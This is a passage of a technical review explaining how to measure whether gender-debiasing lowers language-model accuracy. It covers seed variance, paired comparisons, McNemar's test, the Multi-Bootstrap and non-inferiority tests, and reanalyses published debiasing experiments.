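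The RTE figure probably reflects failed runs more than ordinary variation. The five runs averaged 69.6%, compared with 84.0% for the GLUE version of the same task. Three runs near 84% and two near 47%, which is no better than guessing, would produce almost exactly the reported mean and spread. The mean and standard deviation would then describe none of the runs well, and printing all five scores would be more informative. *Persuasion Index* (2026) had a similar problem with RoBERTa, whose accuracy on one dataset averaged 69.7% over ten seeds, with a standard deviation of 13.9 points.

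Recent models usually vary less, at least on MMLU. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) fine-tuned OLMo-7B and T5-11B on general instructions, with three seeds for each combination of model and data. MMLU accuracy varied by at most two points between seeds, and the standard deviations rounded to zero or one point. *Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?* (2026) reports MMLU standard deviations of about 0.15 to 0.35 points for 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. In *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026), the standard deviation for the small Gemma 4 E2B was 0.8 points when the model answered directly and 0.1 when it reasoned first.

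Other tests are noisier. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, Gemma's scores had a standard deviation of 1.0 point, or about two questions. *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026) reports 0.9 points on the math problems of GSM8K for a very small Qwen model trained with LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) reports results for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with three random seeds and tested on mathematics, science, medicine, finance and code. Most standard deviations were between one and three points, and the largest, on code, was 6.9.

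Even large models can vary widely in accuracy from one seed to another. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek, and its accuracy differed by 7.7 points across three seeds. This was more than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe that the paper tested. The amount of variation also depends on the training method. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, the standard deviation on the same trivia test was 0.1 points for one method and 1.6 for another.

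Most of these figures come from three seeds, which is very few for estimating a standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, the true value could be anywhere from half the estimate to six times as large. *Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?* acknowledges that three runs per setting are too few to establish significance. A debiasing researcher who takes a standard deviation of 0.2 points from another paper would plan for a handful of seeds to detect a half-point drop, but would need 63 seeds per model if the true value were 1.0.

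### Pairing the runs

The invented experiment above can give a much sharper answer if the two models with the same seed share a starting point. Suppose the researcher made each debiased model from the same checkpoint as the original model in its row. Some checkpoints are simply better than others, and subtracting within each row removes that shared luck. In general,

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

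so the more closely the two scores rise and fall together, the less their difference varies.

The five differences in the table have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, so their standard error is 0.25/√5 = 0.11. With five pairs the multiplier is 2.78, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.18 to 0.82. This interval lies above zero, so the same ten scores that earlier left the sign of the effect uncertain are now evidence of a loss. If the true standard deviation of the differences is this small, about five pairs are enough to detect a half-point drop with 80% power, whereas separate runs would require 17 of each model.

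Pairing training runs helps only if their scores are correlated. Using the same seed does not ensure this, because debiasing may change the data or the number of random draws, after which the runs have little in common. Starting both runs from the same checkpoint links them more strongly. The researcher has to choose the pairs before seeing the scores.

### Errors from a finite test set

The intervals so far allow for the seeds but treat the test questions as fixed. If a model answers a share p of N independent questions correctly, the standard error of its accuracy as an estimate for questions of that kind is

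SE = √(p(1 − p)/N)

The standard error of a model's accuracy, when it scores 80% on 1,000 questions, is √(0.8 × 0.2/1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points. If two such models took different tests, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be about 1.8 points.

This formula can understate the uncertainty. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows that related questions, such as several about one passage, carry less information than the same number of unrelated questions. For Anthropic's models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error. The same problem applies to tests built from templates, such as Winogender. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, add that the usual formulas also understate the uncertainty on small test sets, and advise against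 using them on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

Fortunately, the original and debiased models normally answer the same questions, and both tend to get the easy ones right and the hard ones wrong. Suppose, as in the first example of an accuracy cost, that the original model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and the debiased model 794. The full results might look like this:

| | Debiased model right | Debiased model wrong |
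|---|---|---|
| Original model right | 772 | 28 |
| Original model wrong | 22 | 178 |

The psychologist Quinn McNemar pointed out in 1947 that only the questions that exactly one model gets right matter in such a comparison. If the models are equally good, each of these 50 questions is equally likely to favour either model, and the chance that 28 or more favour the original model is 24%. This is the p-value, the probability of a result at least this unfavourable to the debiased model if there is no real difference. By convention, a result is statistically significant when the p-value is below 5%, so this one is not.

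If b is the number of questions that only the original model gets right and c the number that only the debiased model gets right, the accuracy cost is (b − c)/N. Its standard error is

SE = √((b + c)/N − ((b − c)/N)²)/√N

Here the standard error of the drop is 0.7 points, compared with 1.8 points for separate tests. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.8 to 2.0 points, which includes zero, so the drop could be due to chance. On 20,000 questions with the same proportions, the interval would be 0.3 to 0.9 points and the drop would be clearly significant.

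Researchers can plan the number of test questions in the same way as the number of seeds. With 80% power and a 5% significance level, the smallest drop that a test on N questions can detect is about 2.8 × √(f/N), where f is the share of questions that exactly one of the two models answers correctly.

| Test set | Questions | Detectable drop if f is 5% | Detectable drop if f is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
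| ARC Challenge | 1,172 | 1.8 points | 2.6 points |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.5 points | 0.7 points |
| QQP validation set | 40,430 | 0.3 points | 0.4 points |

A single run of ARC is usually not enough to show whether debiasing lowers accuracy by half a percentage point. The effect on accuracy is easier to measure precisely when the debiasing method changes fewer of the model's answers.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, used McNemar's test on models that had been compressed to make them cheaper to run. Like a debiased model, a compressed model is a modified copy that may have lost a little accuracy. They compared Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with a version that stores some intermediate values at lower precision. On 20,282 questions from five benchmarks, accuracy fell by 0.29 points, with a p-value of 0.025. They present this as evidence that their test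 can identify drops of 0.3 points, but the result is less secure because they tested many models.

### The Multi-Bootstrap

McNemar's test accounts only for the choice of questions, and the interval for the five paired runs accounts only for the choice of seeds. Running more seeds on the same test set doesn't show how much the result depends on the questions, because every run uses the same ones. Sellam and colleagues designed the Multi-Bootstrap to account for both seeds and questions. It is a version of the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data already collected.

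Suppose a researcher has an original and a debiased model for each of 25 pre-training seeds, and a record of whether each model answered each of 1,000 test questions correctly. The paired version works as follows:

1. Draw 25 seeds at random from the 25 available, putting each back after it is drawn. Some seeds appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Draw 1,000 questions from the 1,000 available in the same way.
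3. Compute the original models' average accuracy on the drawn questions and seeds, counting repeats as often as they occur. Do the same for the debiased models, with the same draws.
4. Subtract the second average from the first and record the difference.
5. Repeat these steps, for example 1,000 times.

The middle 95% of the recorded differences is an approximate confidence interval for the accuracy drop. The share of differences at or below zero is a p-value for the hypothesis that debiasing does not lower accuracy. If each pre-training seed has several fine-tuning runs, the researcher first averages their results, because runs from the same checkpoint are not independent evidence about pre-training.

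The unpaired version is for models that do not share checkpoints, such as a debiased model trained from scratch. It uses the same questions for both models but draws their seeds separately. This assumes that seed effects are unrelated between the two models. If they are positively related, the method overstates the uncertainty, which is safer than understating it.

Resampling only the examples or only the seeds, rather than both, can make a result look much stronger than it is. When Sellam and colleagues compared the bias scores of two groups of debiased models, the p-value was 0.132 when they resampled both, 0.053 when they resampled only the examples and 0.005 when they resampled only the seeds.

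They also used the paired version, with five seeds, to test whether training BERT for twice as long improves its accuracy. On MNLI, accuracy rose from 83.7% to 84.4%, with a p-value below 0.001. The two sets of bootstrap scores overlapped heavily, but the paired differences were nearly all positive. On RTE the gain was larger, at 1.1 points, but the p-value was 0.14. RTE has a few hundred validation questions and MNLI has nearly ten thousand, so a smaller difference on MNLI can be much stronger evidence.

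The mathematical guarantee for the Multi-Bootstrap applies when there are many seeds and many examples, and five seeds are too few. There are only 126 different ways to draw five seeds from five with replacement, ignoring order, and the bootstrap understates the standard error due to seeds by about 11%. The interval is therefore better read as a lower limit on the uncertainty.

### Why "not significant" does not mean "no cost"

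A significance test checks whether the data contradict the assumption that debiasing does not reduce accuracy. Small or noisy experiments rarely provide enough evidence to reject that assumption. The ten invented runs, analysed without pairing, show no significant loss, yet the confidence interval includes losses of up to 1.23 points. Failing to find a significant drop therefore does not show that a method is harmless, and treating it as proof would reward researchers for running few seeds on a short test. Kübler and colleagues make a related point about their own method, noting that a model that barely passes may still have lost a little accuracy.

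A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the loss is unacceptably large and requires the data to rule this out:

1. Before seeing any results, name the largest accuracy cost that would be acceptable. This is the margin.
2. Estimate the accuracy cost and its 95% confidence interval.
3. Conclude that the cost is acceptable only if the whole interval lies below the margin.

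With a margin of 1 point, the unpaired analysis of the invented runs fails because its interval reaches 1.23, while the paired analysis passes because its interval ends at 0.82. The paired interval also excludes zero, so debiasing does lower accuracy, but probably by less than 1 point.

The 95% interval used here carries a 2.5% risk of wrongly accepting a method whose true accuracy drop equals the margin. Researchers who accept a 5% risk use a 90% interval. An equivalence test also requires any rise in accuracy to be no larger than the margin. *Persuasion Index* reports equivalence results alongside those of McNemar's test, so readers can distinguish evidence of no important difference from a lack of evidence. For debiasing, the one-sided test is usually enough because a rise in accuracy is not a problem.

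A non-inferiority test needs more runs as the true accuracy drop approaches the margin. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points and debiasing does not change accuracy, about 16 seeds per model give an 80% chance of passing with a margin of 0.5 points. If the true drop is 0.25 points, the test needs about 63 seeds per model for the same chance.

Statistics cannot determine what the margin should be, because it depends on how the model will be used. Half a point might be trivial for sorting film reviews but serious for a medical assistant. The margin should be chosen before the results are in, because afterward one can always find a margin just large enough for the model to pass. Each new version should also be compared with the original model. If a developer makes five changes and compares each version only with the previous one, allowing a drop of up to one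 point each time, the model might lose five points without failing a test.

### False alarms from many tasks and methods

The 5% risk of a false alarm applies to each test separately. If five debiasing methods have no effect on accuracy and a researcher tests each on the nine GLUE tasks, the 45 tests will produce about two false alarms on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 90%. Chance will also produce apparent gains, so reporting only the best method or the worst task is misleading.

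The simplest way to account for running several tests is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. *Signs of Struggle* (2025) compares three text classifiers in pairs with McNemar's test, so it requires a p-value below 0.05/3, or 0.0167. Only one of the three pairs meets that threshold, with a p-value of 0.0046.

Kübler and colleagues tested 13 compressed models, for which the corrected significance level would be 0.0038. At that level, the 0.29-point drop (p = 0.025) would no longer be significant, but the 0.61-point drop of another compressed version of the same model (p = 0.00001) would be. Drops of 0.3 points are therefore near the smallest that can be established with about 20,000 questions, even with paired answers.

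Correction has a price, because a stricter level makes real losses easier to miss. For someone checking whether debiasing is harmless, a missed loss may be worse than a false alarm. It can be better to combine the tasks into one test, and Kübler and colleagues offer three ways to do so:

- The pooled test adds up the disagreements from all tasks and applies McNemar's test to the totals. It works best when accuracy falls a little everywhere.
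- The max-drop test takes the task with the strongest evidence of a drop and compares it with simulations of the strongest evidence that chance alone would produce. It works best when the damage is confined to one task.
- Fisher's method combines the p-values of the separate tasks, and its performance is usually between that of the other two.

One method is to run three tests and flag a model if any of them gives a p-value below 5%. This could in theory raise the risk of a false alarm to 15%, although the risk was lower in simulations of the method. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing one test in advance.

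Non-inferiority tests don't always need a correction for multiple comparisons. If the claim is that debiasing lowers accuracy by less than a point on every one of nine tasks, no correction is needed, because every task has to pass and passing all nine by chance is harder than passing one. But a researcher who tests nine tasks and then reports only the four that passed does need a correction.

### What seeds mean when nothing is trained

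Debiasing methods that train a steering vector or a small editing network can be repeated with different training seeds, but some methods, such as prompts and projections computed by formula, have no training run to repeat.

When a paper reports three seeds for a prompt, the seeds usually control how the model samples its answers. Language models often choose each word at random according to its probability, so the same model can answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this prediction noise and distinguishes it from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Repeating the same test measures only prediction noise, so the standard deviation over three runs can be close to zero even if a different set of questions would give a very different result.

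Averaging several answers to each question reduces prediction noise, which is the variation between a model's answers to the same question. Wang finds that in paired comparisons this noise is typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models near 50% accuracy have to differ by about 11 points for significance with one answer per problem and no pairing. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4. Miller calculates that on a test of 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. The ten answers are averaged into one score per question, because treating them as ten independent questions would understate the error.

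Researchers can also set the sampling temperature to zero, which makes the model choose the most probable word each time. Miller advises against this as a way of reducing noise, because it changes the behaviour being tested and can increase the variation between questions. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove all randomness either. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* lists hardware among the causes of unstable scores. Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the chip and how they group the calculations.

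Kübler and colleagues measured the effect with Llama 3.1 8B at temperature zero. Running the same command twice changed whether the answer was right on 1.3% of questions, and changing the hardware or the software that runs the model did so on 2.4% to 2.8%. These changes mostly cancelled out, and overall accuracy moved by at most 0.14 points, though it moved by 0.53 points on one of the smaller benchmarks. Kübler and colleagues also cite other work in which reasoning models' scores differed by up to 9%. If accuracy on a large test drops by 0.1 points with a debiasing prompt, the drop is therefore no larger than a change of graphics card might cause.

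When a debiasing method has no training seed, the closest equivalent is a choice the researcher could reasonably have made differently, such as the wording of the instruction or the list of sentence pairs used to find a gender direction. Ten samples from one prompt show how reliably that prompt works. To support a claim about debiasing prompts in general, the researcher would have to write several prompts and treat each one as a separate run.

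## Experiments repeated over many random seeds

Few researchers have retrained debiased models often enough to tell a half-point drop in accuracy from chance. Orgad and colleagues ran the most informative experiment. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, which has about 120 million parameters, on two tasks, repeating each kind of training with ten random seeds, and published the average and spread of the scores.

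### Predicting occupations from biographies

One task was to predict people's occupations from their biographies in Bias in Bios, a dataset of almost 400,000. Some models were trained on the original training data and others on versions altered by oversampling, subsampling or scrubbing. Oversampling duplicates biographies to balance the genders, subsampling drops biographies to balance them, and scrubbing deletes gendered words.

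| Training data | Mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation | Accuracy cost | Standard error of the cost | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.1 | 0.5 | | | |
| Oversampled | 85.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.5 to 1.3 |
| Subsampled | 86.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.18 | −0.4 to 0.4 |
| Scrubbed | 85.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.18 | 0.6 to 1.4 |

The means and spreads come from the paper, and the last three columns are calculated with the formulas for unpaired runs. The researchers don't define the spreads, which they print after a ± sign, but these are almost certainly standard deviations. If they were standard errors, the accuracy lost through oversampling would be only 1.4 standard errors, and the researchers would be very unlikely to have found it significant in their test.

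The 0.9-point drop from oversampling has a standard error of √(0.5²/10 + 0.4²/10) = 0.20 points. Chance alone is very unlikely to produce a drop more than four times its standard error. A researcher who trained only one model of each kind could still have missed it, because the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 0.4²) = 0.64 points. About 8% of such pairs would show no drop.

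Subsampling did not measurably reduce accuracy. The interval rules out a loss of more than about 0.4 points, or about half a point after allowing for rounding in the published figures. A single pair of runs could easily have suggested a loss, because even if the true loss is zero, one pair in five would show a drop of half a point or more.

A paired analysis might narrow these intervals. The researchers used the same ten seeds for every method, and the seed also determined which biographies went into the test set, so the scores of runs with the same seed probably share some random variation. Pairing the runs would require their individual scores, which the paper does not list.

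The choice of test biographies explains little of the spread. A quarter of all biographies went into the test set. Even if the later balancing by gender removed half of those, the choice of biographies would produce a standard deviation of only about 0.15 points, so most of the variation must come from training.

Subsampling also reduced bias the most. For each occupation, Orgad and colleagues measured the gap between how often the model recognised the women and the men who held it, then correlated these gaps with the share of women in each occupation. A correlation of zero would mean that the gaps do not follow the stereotype. Subsampling lowered the correlation from 0.76 to 0.32. Scrubbing and oversampling, which each reduced accuracy by about a point, lowered it only to 0.70 and 0.73, and the change with oversampling was not statistically significant.

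Scrubbing leaves many clues to a person's gender, and a simple classifier could still recover it from the model's vectors 68.8% of the time, compared with 90.7% without scrubbing. The researchers suggest that oversampling works poorly because repeating the same biographies makes the model more likely to learn the correlations in them.

All of these drops in accuracy come from a gender-balanced test set, on which a model loses no accuracy when it stops guessing from gender. The drops of 0.9 and 1.0 points therefore probably have other causes, such as the repetition in the oversampled data or the unnatural text that scrubbing produces.

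Only 15% of the software engineers in the original training data are women. On a test set with the same proportions, the original model could benefit from guessing by gender, so subsampling would probably lower accuracy. The bound of 0.4 points applies only to the balanced test set.

Orgad and colleagues also trained classifiers on top of RoBERTa without changing RoBERTa, using five seeds. Accuracy was 82.4% with the original data and 83.1% with subsampled data, a gain of 0.7 points with a standard error of 0.14. Subsampling can therefore improve accuracy on a balanced test set, even though it leaves fewer training biographies. Oversampling lowered accuracy by 0.9 points and scrubbing by 1.7.

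In another experiment, they froze the fine-tuned models and retrained only the final layer on the original, unbalanced biographies. The subsampled models' accuracy on the balanced test set fell from 86.1% to 85.3%, and their bias correlation rose from 0.32 to 0.70, which means most of the stereotyping came back.

### Coreference resolution on ordinary text

For the other task, coreference resolution, Orgad and colleagues trained their systems on OntoNotes and measured F1 on its ordinary test set, without balancing it by gender. They tried CDA, anonymisation (which removes the names of people and other entities) and a combination of the two, again with ten seeds each. A negative cost in the table means the score improved.

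| Training data | Mean F1 | Standard deviation | Accuracy cost | Standard error of the cost | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.41 | 0.17 | | | |
| Anonymised | 76.54 | 0.18 | −0.13 | 0.08 | −0.29 to 0.03 |
| CDA | 77.19 | 0.07 | −0.78 | 0.06 | −0.90 to −0.66 |
| CDA and anonymised | 77.25 | 0.23 | −0.84 | 0.09 | −1.03 to −0.65 |

CDA raised F1 by 0.78 points, which is almost 14 standard errors. It also reduced bias on WinoBias, where the F1 gap between sentences that fit gender stereotypes and sentences that contradict them shrank from 6.6 to 2.3 points. Anonymisation alone barely changed F1 and did not reduce the gap, which was 7.3 points.

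The scores vary much less between seeds here than on the biographies, so even a single pair of runs would almost always have shown the gain from CDA.

The gain may not come from the debiasing, because CDA also gives the system more text to learn from. The paper has no control with duplicated but unswapped examples, which would show how much the extra text contributes. When the researchers froze the language model and retrained the layers above it on the original data, the advantage of CDA shrank to 0.3 points. The standard errors reflect only variation between seeds, because every run used the same test documents.

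### CDA on 25 versions of BERT

All of these runs started from the same published RoBERTa checkpoint, so the results might be specific to it. Sellam and colleagues avoided this problem by applying CDA to each of their 25 BERT models. They continued each model's pre-training for 50,000 steps, or 2.5% of the original two million, on text in which they had randomly swapped gendered pronouns. They then froze the original and debiased models and trained five small coreference classifiers on each, 250 in all.

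| | Original | After CDA | Average change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on Winogender | 0.626 | 0.623 | −0.004 | 0.210 |
| Bias correlation | 0.423 | 0.261 | −0.162 | 0.001 |

The bias correlation measures how closely a system's gender preferences for 60 occupations follow US employment statistics. Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) clearly reduced the correlation. Accuracy fell by 0.4 percentage points, a drop that was not statistically significant.

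This experiment measures accuracy on Winogender's 720 template sentences rather than on a general test set. Following stereotypes does not improve overall accuracy on these sentences, so the test cannot show whether CDA removed gender information that is useful in ordinary text. Accuracy also has limited room to fall, because choosing at random between the two people in each sentence would score 50%.

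The p-value of 0.210 also does not establish that accuracy stayed the same. If the bootstrap results roughly follow a bell curve, a one-sided p-value of 0.210 for a drop of 0.4 points implies a standard error of about 0.5 points and a 95% confidence interval for the drop of about −0.6 to 1.4 points. Even with 250 classifiers, the experiment cannot rule out a loss of one point, partly because the test is so short. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because many of the sentences are nearly identical.

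Sellam and colleagues trained another 25 BERT models on the swapped text from the beginning. Their accuracy was 62.2%, compared with 62.3% for the models that received CDA only at the end (p = 0.416). The bias correlation was lower, at 0.19 instead of 0.26, but this difference could easily be chance (p = 0.132).

Resampling only the seeds gives a p-value of 0.005, which would have made an analyst confident that training from scratch reduces bias more than the short additional round does. Acting on that conclusion would have required 40 times as many training steps.

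The same 25 models show how much individual models' answers change without any debiasing. Sellam and colleagues fine-tuned each checkpoint several times and counted how often two of the resulting models gave different answers to the same question.

| Task | Disagreement, same checkpoint | Disagreement, different checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| QQP | 5.0% | 5.9% |
| MNLI | 6.4% | 9.9% |
| RTE | 25.7% | 27.0% |

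A debiasing method that involves retraining will probably change at least as many answers as a new random seed does, even if it does no harm. RTE has only 277 validation questions, so at a disagreement rate of 25.7%, a single pair of runs can reliably detect only accuracy drops of about 8.5 points or more. Claims that debiasing preserved RTE accuracy are therefore weakly supported unless they rest on many runs.

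### Training towards a chosen gender distribution

Shrestha and Srinivasan (2025), in *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions*, fine-tuned models so that the genders they associate with a profession match a chosen distribution. They used short template sentences that pair words such as "brother" and "sister" with 225 professions. From the model's probabilities, they calculated male and female shares for each profession, then trained the model to reduce the distance between these shares and the target. The target was either an equal split for every profession or the actual split in US labour statistics.

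With the equal target, which is ordinary gender debiasing, Shrestha and Srinivasan removed more than 98% of the measured bias from three BERT-family models. They checked general ability with the average GLUE score and with prediction loss, which measures how badly a model fills in hidden words in Wikipedia text.

| Model | Loss before | Loss after | GLUE before | GLUE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
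| DistilBERT | 0.419 | 0.444 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| BERT-base | 0.438 | 0.449 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| BERT-large | 0.888 | 0.993 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The scores after debiasing are averages over five models trained with different seeds, but the paper gives no standard deviations for them. It also rounds GLUE scores to two decimal places, so a drop of almost one percentage point could disappear in the rounding. Five seeds might have been enough to detect a smaller loss, but readers cannot tell from the published figures.

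Scores rose on some tasks and fell on others. BERT-base gained three points on RTE, and BERT-large lost two on CoLA, the grammar task. Without the spread across seeds, both changes are hard to interpret, especially the RTE gain, because RTE is the noisiest task in the previous table.

The prediction loss rose in all three models, by 12% in BERT-large, while the GLUE averages stayed the same. Fine-tuning for each GLUE task may repair the damage, or GLUE scores may not depend much on the ability to predict words.

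An extreme case is AttenD, an older method that equalises the attention a model gives to words such as "he" and "she". When Shrestha and Srinivasan trained BERT-base with it, the loss rose from 0.438 to 10.8. A model that gave each of BERT's roughly 30,000 word pieces the same probability would have a lower loss, about 10.3. Yet the original AttenD paper reported that GLUE scores held up. Those scores came from models trained on other data, so the comparison is indirect, but it suggests that a model can keep its GLUE average while becoming severely worse at predicting words. The damage may lie mostly in the connection to the word-prediction layer, which fine-tuning for GLUE replaces.

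Shrestha and Srinivasan also adjusted two of Meta's Llama models and tested them with the LM Evaluation Harness, a standard collection of benchmarks. Its benchmarks include HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most sensible continuation of a short text, and LAMBADA, in which it predicts the last word of a passage.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B before | Llama 3.1 8B after | Llama 3.2 3B before | Llama 3.2 3B after |
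|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| HellaSwag | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| LAMBADA accuracy | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| GLUE average | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 12.5 | 12.6 | 16.9 | 17.4 |

There was no fine-tuning for separate tasks here that could have hidden damage. However, it is unclear whether the benchmark scores are averages. The researchers write that they generally averaged results over five seeds, but the benchmark table has no spreads and there is no mention of repeats in its caption. Rounding could again hide a drop of almost a point.

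These results are also weak evidence about gender debiasing, because the training made the associations between gender and profession stronger. The Llama models already associated the professions about equally with men and women on the template sentences, so Shrestha and Srinivasan trained them only towards the labour statistics. The results do suggest that adjusting these associations slightly, in either direction, need not do much harm to general ability.

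### Other recent experiments

In *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models*, Hossain, Haque and colleagues (2025) continued the pre-training of BERT and several related models on gender-swapped news sentences, repeating the debiasing ten times with different seeds. Their bias score measures how unequal the probabilities of "he" and "she" are on a logarithmic scale, averaged over 60 occupations. For BERT-base, the score fell from 1.27 to 0.08 ± 0.01, which means that in a typical occupation, one pronoun went from being about 2.4 times as probable as the other to about 1.06 times.

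They found no significant difference in accuracy on SST-2, the film-review task. This is encouraging but narrow evidence, since judging whether a review is positive rarely depends on gender or much general knowledge. They also trained on fewer than 7,000 sentences for each kind of gendered word, which limited how much the training could damage the model.

Repeating the bias measurement does not make the quality measurement more precise. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) gives standard deviations over five seeds for its bias results. It also reports that text written with debiasing prompts was slightly less fluent and coherent, with scores within 0.5 of the original model's. The 0.5 describes the size of the change, not the uncertainty in it.

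Some recent work still reports single figures. In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) used a larger model to rewrite gender-swapped sentences with more natural context, then trained smaller models on them. They measured the language modeling score on StereoSet.

| Model | Original | Ordinary CDA | CDA with added context |
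|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 79.9 | 68.4 | 78.7 |
| GPT-2 | 77.5 | 69.6 | 75.3 |

The losses of about 8 and 11 points from ordinary CDA are probably too large to be due to chance. With added context, the losses are 1.2 points for BERT and 2.2 for GPT-2. Parihar and colleagues conclude that their method does not sacrifice language modeling performance, but without repeated runs, these smaller losses could be real or due to chance.

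The scores, plotted after every pass through the training data, levelled off. This shows that one training run had settled, but a second run with another seed might settle at a different level. Measurements from successive stages of one run are not independent, so they cannot replace runs with other seeds.

### Bias scores also vary between seeds

Bias scores often vary more between runs than accuracy does. Across the ten original coreference systems of Orgad and colleagues, the standard deviation was 0.17 points for F1 on OntoNotes and 1.0 point for the gap on WinoBias. CDA reduced that gap by 4.3 points, a clear improvement despite this variation, but a comparison of two single runs could easily miss a smaller one.

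Much of the variation can arise before any fine-tuning. The bias correlations of the 25 original BERT models ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7, although their accuracy on the same sentences was fairly consistent. To check whether the coreference classifiers were responsible, Sellam and colleagues trained 25 more classifiers on each of five checkpoints. The average bias correlation was 0.37 for one checkpoint and 0.57 for another (p = 0.009). These two checkpoints differed only in their random seed, yet their averages differed by more than the average effect of CDA (0.16). Comparing an original model from one seed with a debiased model from another could therefore make CDA look useless or more than twice as effective as it is.

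The variation is also large for individual professions. Tang and Jiang (2022), in *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models*, calculated the ratio between the probabilities of "he" and "she" for 923 professions in five BERT models pre-trained with different seeds. The ratios from any two models correlated at only about 0.6, so a profession with a strong male association in one model could have a much weaker one in another.

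The ratios also kept changing late in training. Tang and Jiang tracked them in RoBERTa through the second half of pre-training, when the model's prediction loss was barely improving. The standard deviation over time was 21% of the average ratio even for the most stable profession, and 95% for the least stable. A model's score on such a bias test can therefore change noticeably while its overall ability to predict text stays about the same.

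## Task systems retrained to reduce gender bias

Before general-purpose language models became common, researchers usually trained a separate system for each task, such as resolving coreference, detecting abusive posts or translating English into German. Each task had a standard test set, so the accuracy cost of debiasing was the drop in the score on that test. The main studies date from 2018 to 2020, and their systems are far weaker than current models. None of the studies reports a standard deviation across random seeds, so their smallest differences could be due to chance.

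### Coreference resolution

Zhao and colleagues traced part of the bias in coreference systems to OntoNotes, the text used to train them. More than 80% of the entities that OntoNotes refers to with gendered pronouns are male, and mentions of men are more than twice as likely as mentions of women to include a job title. The researchers therefore replaced names with codes and used CDA to add a gender-swapped copy of the text, so that "John went to his house" could become "E1 went to her house". They also removed gender bias from the word vectors and word lists the systems used.

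They retrained two systems, a neural network and an older one built on hand-designed features. The table gives each system's F1 on the OntoNotes test set and the gap between its F1 scores on stereotypical and anti-stereotypical WinoBias sentences. Some pronouns in WinoBias can be resolved from grammar alone, while others require knowledge of the world.

| System | OntoNotes F1 | Gap, knowledge sentences | Gap, grammar sentences |
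|---|---|---|---|
| Neural, original | 67.2 | 27.2 | 11.3 |
| Neural, debiased | 66.5 | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| Feature-based, original | 64.0 | 4.6 | 10.7 |
| Feature-based, debiased | 63.6 | 1.7 | 0.6 |

Debiasing nearly eliminated the gaps and lowered F1 by 0.7 and 0.4 points. Results on the development data suggest that swapping genders caused little of this loss. Replacing the names with codes lowered the neural system's F1 from 67.7 to 66.4 but left most of the bias in place. Adding the swapped text and the debiased word vectors then changed F1 by another 0.1 points.

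The neural system also seems to have made little use of gender stereotypes on ordinary text, and so to have had little accuracy to lose when it stopped using them. When Zhao and colleagues swapped the genders in the development data, its F1 fell only from 66.4 to 65.9.

On the grammar sentences, however, the gap closed mostly because the neural system got worse at the stereotypical ones. Its F1 on those fell from 88.6 to 78.4, while its F1 on the others rose only from 77.3 to 78.0, so the average fell by 4.7 points. On the development half of WinoBias, the same average rose by 0.4 points, so it is hard to tell from single runs whether the loss is real.

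In *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018) debiased the same neural system without hiding names. Their version of CDA leaves a gendered word alone if it refers to a named person, so "Queen Elizabeth" does not become "King Elizabeth". They measured bias with sentences like "The doctor ran because he was late", recording how much the system's score for linking "doctor" to the pronoun changed when "he" became "she". CDA reduced the average change by 66%, and F1 rose from 67.2 to 67.4. This fits the explanation that hiding names caused most of the loss in the other study.

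Lu and colleagues compared CDA with debiasing the word vectors, which removes the gender component from the vectors of words like "doctor". They tested both on a second system that adjusts its word vectors during training, so they could debias the vectors either before or after training.

| Debiasing step | F1 | Change in bias |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.10 | |
| Word vectors, before training | 68.82 | −15% |
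| Word vectors, after training | 66.04 | −69% |
| CDA | 69.02 | −68% |
| CDA, and word vectors before training | 68.50 | −75% |
| CDA, and word vectors after training | 66.12 | −31% |

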